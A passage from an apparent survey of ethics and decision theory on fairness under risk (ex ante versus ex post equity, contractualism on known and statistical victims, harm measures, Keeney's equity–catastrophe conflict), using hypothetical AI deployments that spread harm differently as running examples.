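| Bob's level | Ann takes 36 | Ann tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 18.5 |
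| 100 | 64 | 62.5 |

The toss is better if Bob is at 4 and worse if he is at 100, although the toss does not affect him. Bob could be someone who died long ago, since past generations are the clearest example of people who face no more risk. Including them makes a decision about the future depend on how well people lived centuries ago. If the evaluator counts only present and future people, the evaluation can change as people die.

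It might seem easy to add a requirement that unaffected people who face no risk should make no difference. Fleurbaey proves that this leads back to utilitarianism. Compare three prospects in which heads and tails are equally likely:

| Prospect | Ann | Bob | Equivalent, heads | Equivalent, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ann gambles | 100 or 2 | 50 | 72.9 | 18 |
| Both gamble together | 74 or 24 | 74 or 24 | 74 | 24 |

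If Bob's presence makes no difference, Ann's gamble is better than safety, because it raises her expectation from 50 to 51 and doesn't affect him. Safety is better than the shared gamble, which gives each of them an expectation of 49, so Ann's gamble must be better than the shared one. But the shared gamble has the higher equivalent whether the coin lands heads or tails, so dominance requires it to be at least as good as Ann's. The contradiction disappears only if the evaluator stops caring about inequality between 100 and 50, or between 2 and 50.

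Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general, but offers some considerations that soften it. One is that comparisons with past generations may not be so strange. Under some versions of the rule, the past matters only if bad luck could leave future people worse off than their ancestors, which many people already find especially worrying. Principles of sustainability reflect a similar concern.

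These versions use fixed weights for ranks, such as 2/3 for the worse-off person and 1/3 for the better-off one. They evaluate options in line with people's expected well-being as long as nobody changes rank between states. Suppose Ann can have 45 for certain or the same toss between 100 and 0. If Bob is at 100, Ann is never above him, and the toss scores higher, 66.7 to 63.3, in line with her expected well-being. If Bob is at 50, the toss puts her either above or below him, and the certain 45 scores higher, 46.7 to 41.7. An evaluator who accepts rank weights can therefore ignore unaffected people in more cases, though not in all.

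Fleurbaey and Zuber extend the approach to well-being measures other than the scale on which people evaluate their own gambles, such as measures based on income or health. This flexibility also has a drawback. Suppose society ranks prospects by expected utility, respects people's preferences among results that are certain or equally shared, and doesn't let individual attitudes to risk affect how it ranks results that are certain. Under mild further assumptions, that last ranking must depend only on the worst-off person.

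### Ranking the four deployments

In the earlier comparison of four AI deployments, A always harmed the same person, B picked its victim from all 100 people, C picked from ten, and D harmed everyone in one state out of 100. The expected average well-being is 99 in all four. With square roots, the three inequality-averse rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante equivalent | 98.01 | 99 | 98.98 | 99 |
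| Expected equivalent | 98.01 | 98.01 | 98.01 | 99 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 990 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

The ex ante rule separates A, B and C, which no risk measure applied to the total can do. It ranks A last because one person there has an expected well-being of 0. The gap between A and B averages 0.99 points per person, or 99 points across all 100 people, which is almost as much as the loss from one more victim. When the risk is concentrated on ten people instead of one, the loss is much smaller, about 2.4 points in total.

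Under the expected equivalent, A, B and C tie because each always leaves one person at 0 and 99 at 100. D comes first because none of its states has any inequality. CVaR of the total ranked D last. An evaluator who worries about catastrophes may find ranking D first alarming, but Fleurbaey accepts such results.

His example is a hazard that could kill either or both of two people, each with probability 1/2. If they are the whole population, and death lowers well-being from 100 to 0, the expected equivalent falls by:

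- 75 if exactly one of them is certain to die,
- 62.5 if their risks are independent, and
- 50 if they live or die together.

The expected number of deaths is one in each case. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may spare everybody. He concedes that preferring a shared risk to independent ones is less intuitive, but attributes this to an illusion about catastrophes. Keeney found a conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophe for independent risks, and *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* shows that a corresponding conflict doesn't depend on independence.

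The additive rule gives all four deployments the same score. It adds up square roots over all 10,000 combinations of person and state, so the score depends on the number of zeros, which is 100 in each deployment, and not on how they are arranged. Although the rule is averse to inequality between known outcomes, it is no better than the expected total at telling these deployments apart.

### Mixing the two timings

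An obvious compromise is to give some weight to expectations and some to outcomes. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, looked for a family of measures that allows this. A simple member averages two numbers, the expected value of the Gini index and the Gini index of people's expectations. For two people the Gini index is 0.5 when one has everything and 0 when they are equal. In Diamond's example the results are as follows:

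| Policy | Expected Gini | Gini of expectations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the prize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equal division | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average puts the toss between the other two, which probably matches most people's judgement. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* points out that the usual families of inequality measures don't include this average, but the min-of-means family does. Each measure in that family is the lowest of several weighted averages of the numbers in the table.

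Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derives a mixed rule for a person who is partly self-interested. If U(x) is the value the person attaches to an allocation x of payoffs, the value of a lottery over allocations is

δU(E[x]) + (1 − δ)E[U(x)].

U is the person's own payoff minus penalties for envy, when someone else has more, and for guilt, when someone else has less. The first term applies U to the expected payoffs, and the second averages U over the possible final payoffs. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about equal chances compared with equal outcomes. Among other things, Saito requires that a lottery at least as good as another on both terms be at least as good overall.

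People's choices can reveal δ. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni asked 60 people to keep one euro, donate it to the Red Cross, or let chance decide with equal probability. A quarter let chance decide. In Saito's model, someone deciding who gets an indivisible good takes it for themselves unless δ is large enough. With an envy penalty of 1 and a guilt penalty of 0.6 per unit of difference, δ must be at least 0.875 for an equal chance to be the best choice. But these choosers have a stake in the result, and an impartial evaluator could reasonably use a different weight.

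If an evaluator gives equal weight to the ex ante equivalent and the expected equivalent, the four deployments get 98.01, 98.51, 98.49 and 99. The mixture is the only rule considered here that separates all four, and it ranks them D, B, C, A. But Fleurbaey and colleagues object that mixed criteria typically inherit the problems of both parents. A variation on the climate example illustrates this. Let the lucky half end up at 100 and the unlucky half at 16. Everyone expects 58, and the equivalent in either scenario is 49, so the mixed value is 53.5. The evaluator therefore has to:

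- prefer climate change to a certain 50 for everyone, although its result is worse in both scenarios, and
- prefer a certain 55 for everyone to climate change, although everyone expects more from climate change.

Fleurbaey and colleagues study a different kind of mixture, in which a person's situation in each state includes what might have happened in the others. In one example, the evaluator averages what a person ends up with and what that person could have expected. With equal weights, the winner of Diamond's toss counts as having 3 and the loser as having 1. The equivalent is 1.87, between the 1 for giving Ann the prize and the 2 for dividing it. This agrees with the mixed Gini measure but doesn't violate dominance, because a loss after a fair toss counts as a different result from a loss without one.

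Dominance also becomes much less demanding once outcomes include lost chances. In the last climate example, an unlucky person at 16 counts as having 37 because they might have been at 100, though that person might not agree that a missed chance more than doubles their well-being. With this change, the equivalent rises from 49 to 56. Climate change is then better than a certain 50 in both scenarios, so dominance no longer counts against it.

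Richer descriptions don't remove the dilemma either. If the evaluator adds square roots of these adjusted levels, the shared gamble between 100 and 0 becomes one between 75 and 25. Its expected square root is 6.83, still below the 7 for a certain 49. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, an additive rule that respects expectations when there is no inequality must ignore inequality in outcomes. They conclude that an inequality-averse observer must accept at least one of irrationality, paternalism, or a rule that cannot evaluate groups separately.

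### The price of each timing in recent work

Three papers from 2026 examine what must be given up for fair chances or fair outcomes in particular settings. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) considers two financial institutions that must each take on one of two losses. Assigning the worse loss to one of them is unfair, so a regulator tosses a coin to decide who takes it. The paper defines the fairness premium as the sum of the two institutions' risk figures under the coin toss, minus the sum under a fixed assignment.

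In the example, one position always loses 0 and the other loses 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Their risks, measured by CVaR for the worst half of cases, are 0 and 5/3. If a coin toss decides which institution gets which position, each institution faces a risk of 1. The sum of the risks rises from 5/3 to 2, a fairness premium of 1/3, even though the combined loss is unchanged in every state. The institutions can remove this premium by agreeing in advance that whoever gets the safe position pays the other 0.5, which lowers each institution's risk to 5/6.

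Blier-Wong and colleagues show that such payments can always bring the premium as close to zero as one likes if the regulator uses CVaR, but not if it uses value at risk. They see this as another reason to prefer CVaR. An average of two CVaRs at different levels can also leave a premium that no payment removes.

A premium of the same kind appeared earlier, when the average of everyone's own CVaR was 0.01 in deployment A and 1 in B. Summed over 100 people, CVaR is 1 in A and 100 in B, where the victim is chosen at random. If the harm were a loss of money, the 99 lucky people could each pay the victim a hundredth of it. Everyone would then lose the same small amount for certain, and the sum would return to 1. If the harm is death, payments can't spread the loss in this way.

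*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to put a single facility, such as a clinic. People report where they live, and the harm to each person is measured by their distance from the clinic. If one person lives at −1 and another at 1, the midpoint is ideal, at a distance of 1 from both. But if the planner always uses the midpoint, the person at 1 can claim to live at 3, which moves the clinic to where they actually live. The planner needs a rule under which nobody can lower their expected distance by lying.

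One such rule for locations along a line is to choose the leftmost or rightmost reported location with equal probability. Everyone's expected distance is then half the length of the whole stretch, and no rule can make the highest expected distance smaller. The rule is therefore ideal by this measure of fair chances, but in the example one of the two people always ends up at a distance of 2. If fair outcomes are measured by the expected value of the greatest distance, even the best honest rule can guarantee only 1.5 times the ideal.

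The gap is smaller on a map. Barak and Talgam-Cohen find a rule that keeps the highest expected distance within 1.598 times the ideal, and prove that any rule that gives people no reason to lie has a worst-case ratio of at least 1.605 for the expected greatest distance. Both ratios approach 2 when location has many dimensions, as when people disagree on many political issues. A planner can always achieve 2 by putting the facility wherever one person chosen in advance wants it. These are worst-case ratios, so a rule may do much better for a typical group.

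The difference can be far larger when help must go out before all the needs are known. In *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026), a planner divides one unit of a resource among n people who arrive one after another. How much good the resource does each person is random, and the planner learns it only when that person arrives. The planner cannot take back shares already given out. The benchmark is a "prophet" who knows everyone's needs from the start.

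Their measure of fairness is the equally distributed equivalent for Atkinson's function, with the same parameter for inequality aversion, here written γ. In the ex ante version the planner maximises the equivalent of people's expected benefits, and in the ex post version the expected equivalent, as in Fleurbaey's rule. If the planner knows the probabilities, the guaranteed share of the prophet's result is:

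| Aversion to inequality | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| γ between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| γ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| γ above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n |

At γ = 1, giving everyone an equal share is the best ex post policy whatever their needs turn out to be, so knowing the future doesn't help. When γ is above 1, a large benefit for one person does little to make up for a tiny benefit for another, and the planner may have given away too much before the neediest person arrives. With 100 people and γ = 2, the planner can guarantee half of the prophet's result for fair expectations but only 1% for fair outcomes.

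The ex ante guarantee depends on the planner knowing the probabilities. Dütting and colleagues prove that a planner who has only past samples needs a moderate number of them to guarantee some fixed share of the prophet's result when γ is at most 1. When γ is above 1, no finite number of samples can guarantee more than 1/n. In their proof, one person needs almost the whole resource, but the planner can't identify that person because the samples are too similar across the possible cases.

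## Known victims and statistical victims

The rules in the last section rank whole prospects, whereas contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, starts from individual complaints. It holds that an action is right if it follows from a principle nobody can reasonably reject, and that people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. No headache gives anyone a complaint as strong as Ann's, so contractualism requires us to save her even if a billion people get headaches.

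Contractualists don't add complaints together, because each belongs to a separate person. C. S. Lewis pointed out that if two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody suffers twice the pain. A total-harm measure still counts twice the pain. But contractualists also need to say how strong a person's complaint is when they bear only a risk of harm.

### One child or a million

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

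- The safe vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- The selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors know.

Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which discounts a complaint about a harm by the probability of suffering it. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to full health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. Each child's expected value is then 9.99 with the risky vaccine and 8 with the safe one, so the risky vaccine is better on this view. The selective vaccine ranks last because 1,000 known children would be certain to die, so their complaints would not be discounted.

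In ex post contractualism, the right choice depends instead on the strongest complaint that anyone will have once the outcome is known. The risky vaccine will kill about 1,000 children, and the chance that it kills none is practically zero. Losing a life is worse than losing the use of a leg, so the safe vaccine is the right choice on this view.

Frick's main argument is that if Ann were the only patient, a doctor who cared about her alone would choose the risky vaccine, and the same reasoning applies to each of the million children. Afterwards, the doctor could tell every family that the choice had been the best one for their child. The argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives everyone a higher expected well-being than any alternative does. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects its conclusion.

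The argument is straightforward because every child faces the same gamble. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that routine activities that benefit society don't expose each person to the same risk. Lorries, for example, endanger people who live beside main roads more than people who don't.

Ex ante contractualism also favours known victims. Suppose Jones is trapped in a mine and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because he faces certain death without the rescue, while each of the other miners would have their risk reduced by only two percentage points.

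With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but nobody's individual complaint would be stronger. Frick concedes that rescuing Jones could then be a mistake, and would use other moral principles, such as concern for overall well-being, to correct the result. Rüger considers this ad hoc, because ex post contractualists could do the same and because a theory that has to be corrected whenever its results look wrong has little value of its own.

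### Small risks and a certain death

A series of cases from *Risking life and limb* (Otsuka 2015) tests both versions. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes these cases and adds the last one in the table. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen threatens millions of people. If it is stopped one way, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, would lose a leg. The alternatives expose each of 40 million Californians to a 1 in 40 million risk of death.

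| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one person with a certain genetic trait, whom nobody can identify | 100% |
| Wheel | A random device kills exactly one person | 100% |
| Guns | A separate random device threatens each person | 63% |
| Gas | A gas either kills everyone or does no harm | 1 in 40 million |

Every case has an expected death toll of one. An ex ante contractualist who discounts each Californian's complaint will sacrifice a Californian rather than Bob's leg, because each Californian faces a 1 in 40 million risk of death, which is the sort of risk people take when they cross a road. Otsuka thinks that Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel, since somebody in California would otherwise die.

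If the authorities used the guns on five occasions, the chance of at least one death would be over 99%. Yet each person's total risk would be only about 1 in 8 million, so their ex ante complaint would still be trivial.

Rüger argues that ex ante contractualism even brings back the adding up of harms across people that contractualists wanted to avoid. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25, which lowers each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, her complaint is by far the strongest, and we must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being in the weakest one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain kills that person and 9.52 if the villain disfigures the others, so the ex ante view favours the killing.

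This result depends on the number of hostages. With 21 hostages the two options tie, and with fewer the ex ante view would save the person in the weakest box. Yet nobody's injury gets worse when the villain takes another hostage. Appealing to overall well-being doesn't help, because 25 losses of half a point add up to more than one loss of 10.

### Would the ex post view ban driving?

Lorries that supply a country's shops will almost certainly kill someone this year. If that person's complaint counts in full, it outweighs any one shopper's complaint about more expensive food, and the lorries have to stop. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that compare complaints one person at a time work only for a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct that carries some risk to others.

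The objection is strongest against the version Zameska describes, which counts the full value of an outcome, however improbable. A milder version discounts the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anyone suffers the harm. This weakens the objection for a single car journey, but not for a national transport system that is nearly certain to kill somebody.

Discounting creates another difficulty, which Steuwer demonstrates with Gas. In Wheel, the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, is certain to die, so that person's complaint counts in full. In Guns it counts at 63%. In Gas it counts at only one forty-millionth, because that is the chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one does. The milder ex post view therefore permits Gas and forbids Wheel, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. We could instead add up everyone's discounted complaints, from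 the worst-off person down, but the sum would be one death in every case, which is just the expected number of deaths.

In the four AI deployments compared earlier, harm takes a person from 100 to 0. The strongest complaint about each deployment, measured in points of well-being, is:

| Version | A: one known victim | B: one of 100, by chance | C: one of ten, by chance | D: everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
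| Ex ante | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ex post, discounted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Steuwer proposes a third view, on which the strength of a complaint depends on objective chance rather than on what we know. In Dust, the Californian with the genetic trait already exists and is certain to die, so they have a full complaint even though nobody knows who they are. In Wheel, nobody is doomed in advance, so each person has only a tiny complaint. Frick would say that we can justify the dust to each Californian if finding the victim is impossible or too expensive. Steuwer replies that the contractualist test is whether an action could be justified to a person, which doesn't depend on knowing who that person is.

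On Steuwer's view, the complaint about deployment B could be 1 or 100. If the system will fail the one user who speaks a certain dialect, that user is doomed from the start, even if the developer has never tested the dialect. A lottery seems fairer, but a computer's random number generator usually calculates its results from a starting value, so the loser may be doomed as soon as someone sets that value. It seems odd that this should make a complaint a hundred times stronger. Rüger also doubts that objective chances exist, and thinks a moral theory shouldn't depend on them.

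### Deciding as if fully informed

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) argues against the ex ante Pareto principle. In its example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with the same medicine. The first medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, at a well-being of 0.8. The second leaves one child with perfect sight, at 1, and the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. Each child's expected well-being is therefore 0.825 with the second medicine, so it is better by the ex ante Pareto principle.

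Now suppose Teresa could consult Adam's and Bill's guardians, who know how the gamble would turn out. If it would favor Adam, his guardian would ask for the gamble and Bill's would ask for the equal medicine. Teresa gives priority to the worse off, so she would side with Bill's guardian and choose the equal medicine. She would make the same choice if the gamble would favor Bill, so she can work out what to choose without consulting either guardian.

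Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their principle of full information says that if we know we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, we should already rank them that way. The principle resembles the dominance requirement in Fleurbaey's theorem, but their argument here concerns what we can say to the loser. If we tell Bill that the gamble was in his interest, we are appealing to the judgment of a guardian who would have changed his mind if he had known more.

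The argument assumes that Teresa would prefer 0.8 for both children to a certain outcome of 1 for one child and 0.65 for the other. A utilitarian would prefer the unequal outcome, because its total is 1.65 rather than 1.6. The argument also fails if Adam is the only patient, or if both children are certain to have the same outcome, because the better choice then depends on how the gamble turns out.

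Someone might reply that fair chances matter in themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this as Broome did, by counting the lost chance as part of the outcome. Teresa must then decide whether the fair chance makes up for the inequality, and full information alone no longer settles the matter.

If Adam and Bill were adults, they could ask for the gamble, and respect for their autonomy might seem to require Teresa to agree. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that deferring to poorly informed preferences promotes autonomy. They add that Teresa owns the medicine, so she isn't taking away a choice that belongs to the patients. The ownership argument is less convincing for a doctor, whom patients employ to act for them, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor may have good reason to do what both patients want.

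Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss a real example from 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. Screening would still have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that public officials shouldn't treat a slightly better expected outcome for everyone as decisive, even if a doctor advising one woman should.

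*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* suggests a way to keep part of the principle. The paper argues that ex ante Pareto is not fully defined. A person's expectations can depend on how we describe them. "Adam" can expect 0.825 from the gamble, but "the child who ends up worse off" can expect only 0.65, and they may be the same boy. On the paper's preferred reading, which it calls supervaluationist, the principle favours an option only if it is better for everyone under every such description.

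The gamble fails this test, so the principle no longer conflicts with full information. But the risky vaccine fails it too, since it is certain to be worse than the safe one for "the first child to die of the virus". The repaired principle therefore can't support the risky vaccine, as Frick needs it to.

### One person's gamble

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to prioritarianism because it treats a gamble for one person like a conflict between two people. Suppose Tom is equally likely to have a well-being of 10 or 80, and a doctor has to choose a treatment while he is unconscious. One treatment would raise his well-being to 20 if it is 10, and the other would raise it to 91 if it is 80. His expected well-being is 50 with the first treatment and 50.5 with the second.

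A prioritarian who uses the square root of well-being prefers to help in the bad case, where the root rises by 1.31 instead of 0.60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is reasonable to do what is best for Tom on average. If he turns out badly off, the doctor can tell him that the choice gave him the better prospect. The doctor couldn't say that to Tom if the larger benefit had been certain to go to someone else, Ted. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think prioritarianism ignores this difference and so fails to take the unity of a person's life seriously.

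In his 2012 reply, Parfit adds a case between these two. Either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the reverse, with equal probability. The doctor can raise whoever is badly off to 20 or whoever is well off to 91. Otsuka would help the one who is badly off. But Tom's prospects are the same as when he was the only patient, so the doctor could give him the same justification for choosing the larger expected benefit. If that justification doesn't answer Tom's complaint when Ted is present, Parfit doesn't see why it should when Tom is alone.

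Fleurbaey's expected equivalent gives the results that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want. For Tom alone, the equivalent is his own level, so the rule chooses 50.5 over 50. For Tom and Ted, using square roots, the equivalent is 45 if the badly off one is helped and 40.3 if the well-off one is helped. Anyone who accepts Parfit's reply has to reject this pattern too.

Parfit also argues that we should be more cautious on another person's behalf than that person has to be. If Tom were awake and asked for the treatment with the higher expected benefit, a prioritarian could respect his wish. This weakens the charge of paternalism, but it doesn't help when an AI system affects millions of people and nobody has asked them what they want.

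Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider Tom in isolation, and they agree that inequality between him and other people could change what the doctor should do. So Parfit looks for a case without inequality. He compares two imagined hells. In the first, 15 people each suffer agony for 100 years. In the second, a billion people each suffer it for one minute. The second contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit finds the first clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain this judgement, but egalitarians can't, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off.

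### Measuring harm the way people see it

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, try to build a measure that comes closer to people's judgements than a plain sum does. They start with one person and no uncertainty. If an action causes an outcome with utility u, and the alternative would have led to utility u′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where d is a default level that the person can reasonably expect. If there are several alternatives, the largest value counts.

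Suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip, which has a utility of 0.2, but the customer has only $5. A tip of $5 causes no harm, because the customer couldn't have given more. A tip of $1 causes harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

The choice of default can reverse a ranking. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at 0.5, while surgery restores full health, at 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient. If the default is 1, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is better. If the default is 0.5 because the patient is used to being ill, the drug does no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so the drug is better. Beckers and colleagues see this as sensible caution when a good enough result is guaranteed. But it also means that leaving people in poor health counts as harmless once they are used to it.

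To handle uncertainty, they replace each probability with a weight that reflects how people react to it. For a harm of one unit that strikes person i with probability pᵢ, the weighted total is

w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ).

Hoda Heidari, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy used this formula in 2021 to explain government policies. They assumed that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. According to Beckers and colleagues, policies that governments often adopt seem to minimise harm weighted in this way.

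Beckers and colleagues cite psychological work, going back to a 1997 study by Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein, which suggests that people find it especially troubling to concentrate all the risk on one person. Overweighting small probabilities makes concentrating the risk look better. If a 1% risk gets a weight of 0.05 and certainty a weight of 1, deployment A, which harms one known person, scores 1 and deployment B scores 100 × 0.05 = 5, so A looks better. A would score worse only if the weight for a 1% risk were below 0.01.

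Beckers and colleagues add a separate penalty for concentrated harm. The evaluator lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. A group can be as small as one person. If any group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than a margin β, the evaluator adds a fixed amount α to the total. With a margin of 0.05 and unweighted probabilities, A and C incur the penalty and B and D don't.

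The penalty is the same however far a group exceeds the margin. It also depends on each person's expected harm, so it follows the ex ante view and is unaffected by the certainty that B will have a victim. Beckers and colleagues leave the values of α and β open, and say that more work is needed to find out how well their approach matches people's judgements.

### What preferences can show

Many people care more about saving a known person than a statistical one, but Rüger doubts that this psychological fact is morally relevant. A preference can alert an evaluator to something that a total leaves out, such as the unfairness of choosing one person to bear every risk. It can also come from a mistake about probabilities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that this led to significantly more deaths.

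A measure that copied people's reactions would repeat such mistakes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car has a 1 in 1 million chance of a fatal crash on a trip at the speed limit and half that chance at 80% of the limit. They explain the popular preference for the faster speed by giving both probabilities a weight of zero. Over a billion trips, the faster speed would kill about 500 more people, and a measure using those weights would count none of these deaths.

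The same person may also weight the same probability differently in different situations. The philosopher Alastair Norcross describes five million people who each run a one in a million risk of dying, so the expected number of deaths is five. Most people find this risk acceptable when it comes from driving to buy headache pills, but consider it worse than one certain death when it comes from a poisonous gas.

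Beckers and colleagues suggest that the difference may be reasonable because people value being able to drive to the pharmacy but get little from living near a factory that produces poisonous gas. If that is the reason, an evaluator should record who benefits from a risk and who agreed to it, and leave the probabilities unchanged.

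## Equal risk against avoidance of catastrophe

A factory that could release poisonous gas raises two concerns. People who live beside it bear far more risk than everyone else, and one accident could kill many of them at once. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Ralph Keeney showed that these concerns conflict for anyone who judges hazards only by the number of deaths.

### Keeney's result for two people

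Suppose a hazard threatens Ann and Bob, and the expected number of deaths is one. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, exactly one person dies. If each independently has a 50% risk, there is a 25% chance that neither dies, a 50% chance that one dies and a 25% chance that both die. Sharing the risk is fairer to Ann, but it raises the chance of losing both from zero to 25%.

The same thing happens whenever two independent risks become more equal. Let the risks be p and q, and let u(k) be the value an evaluator gives to k deaths. Both people die with probability pq, so the expected value is

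(1 − p − q)u(0) + (p + q)u(1) + pq[u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

If p + q stays the same, only the last term can change, and pq is largest when the two risks are equal. An evaluator who always prefers more equal risks therefore needs the bracket to be positive, which means preferring an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, states that the same conflict arises for any number of people with independent risks.

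CVaR penalises spread in the total number of deaths, so it favours the arrangement with a certain victim. For the worst quarter of cases, it is 1 if Ann is sure to die and 2 if she and Bob share the risk. Although the measure is anonymous, minimising it puts all the risk on one of them.

The effect persists in larger groups. The next table compares deployment A, assuming the harm is death, with a new arrangement in which each of the 100 people has an independent 1% risk of dying.

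| | One certain victim | 100 independent risks of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0 | 36.6% |
| One death | 100% | 37.0% |
| Two deaths | 0 | 18.5% |
| Three or more | 0 | 7.9% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 4.4 |

If risks are independent and pᵢ is person i's probability of death, the variance of the number of deaths is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all persons. For a fixed expected number of deaths, this variance is largest when everyone has the same risk. With one expected death, for example, it is 0 if one person is certain to die and no one else is at risk, and 0.99 if 100 people each have a 1% risk.

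### Equal probabilities and shared fate

Equalizing individual risks doesn't always widen the spread of total deaths. In an example from Gajdos and colleagues, a hurricane may destroy one of two cities with 50 inhabitants each. Suppose each city has a 10% chance of destruction, and the government can either remove the risk to one city or halve it for both. Either way, there is a 10% chance that exactly 50 people die. Halving the risk for both cities is fairer, because everyone then faces a 5% risk, and it leaves the distribution of total deaths unchanged.

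Correlation can also change the total while leaving each person's risk alone. If Ann and Bob each have a 50% risk, the probability that both die can be anything from 0 to 50%:

| Relation between the risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death rules out the other | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| They live or die together | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Each step down the table takes 50 percentage points of probability from one death and divides them equally between no deaths and two. So, as Fleurbaey points out, an evaluator who maximises expected value over numbers of deaths and prefers independent risks to one certain death must also prefer a shared fate to independent risks. They can't prefer independent risks for their fairness and also reject a shared fate for its larger chance that both people die.

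If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death and every pair has the same correlation r, the variance of the number of deaths is 0.99 × (1 + 99r). It is 0 in deployment B, where exactly one person dies and r is −1/99, and 99 in deployment D, where everyone lives or dies together and r is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 nearly doubles the variance compared with independence. People who rely on the same AI model may be exposed to the same faults, so their risks may be at least slightly correlated.

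Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, analysed six possible requirements for spreading a given expected number of deaths over the four outcomes for two people, and identified which are compatible. People disagree about shared fates even when the personal risks are equal. Gajdos and colleagues imagine four passengers on a sinking boat whose lifeboat is built for two. They can draw lots for the two places, or all climb in and face an even chance that the lifeboat sinks. Each passenger has a 50% risk of dying either way. Someone who fears catastrophes would draw lots, and someone who thinks it fairer to share the same fate would put everyone in the lifeboat.

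A factory example from the same paper goes further. Five workers have fixed personal risks, and the number of deaths has the same distribution under three shift plans. The plans differ only in the company people would have if they died:

| Plan | Chance of dying alone | Chance of dying with two others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1: 1/4 | Workers 2 and 3: 1/8 each; workers 4 and 5: 1/4 each |
| 2 | Workers 2 and 3: 1/8 each | Workers 1, 4 and 5: 1/4 each |
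| 3 | Workers 1 and 3: 1/8 each | Workers 1 and 2: 1/8 each; workers 4 and 5: 1/4 each |

Gajdos and colleagues rank plan 3 first because it spreads the risk of dying alone more evenly than plan 1, and the risk of dying with two others more evenly than plan 2. Whether plan 1 or plan 2 is better depends on how bad it is to face death alone. This concern makes sense for soldiers on patrol, who know one another, but less sense for strangers harmed by the same software error.

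A more detailed description of risk takes more data. For 100 people, 199 numbers describe everyone's personal risk and the distribution of deaths. Adding each person's chance of dying in a group of each size raises the total to 9,901, and a full description of who might die with whom takes more than 10³⁰ numbers.

*Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (Fishburn and Straffin, 1989) also identifies what it calls dispersive equity. As Gajdos and colleagues describe it, a society may want to spread deaths across families or neighbourhoods instead of concentrating them in a few.

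### The case for avoiding catastrophes

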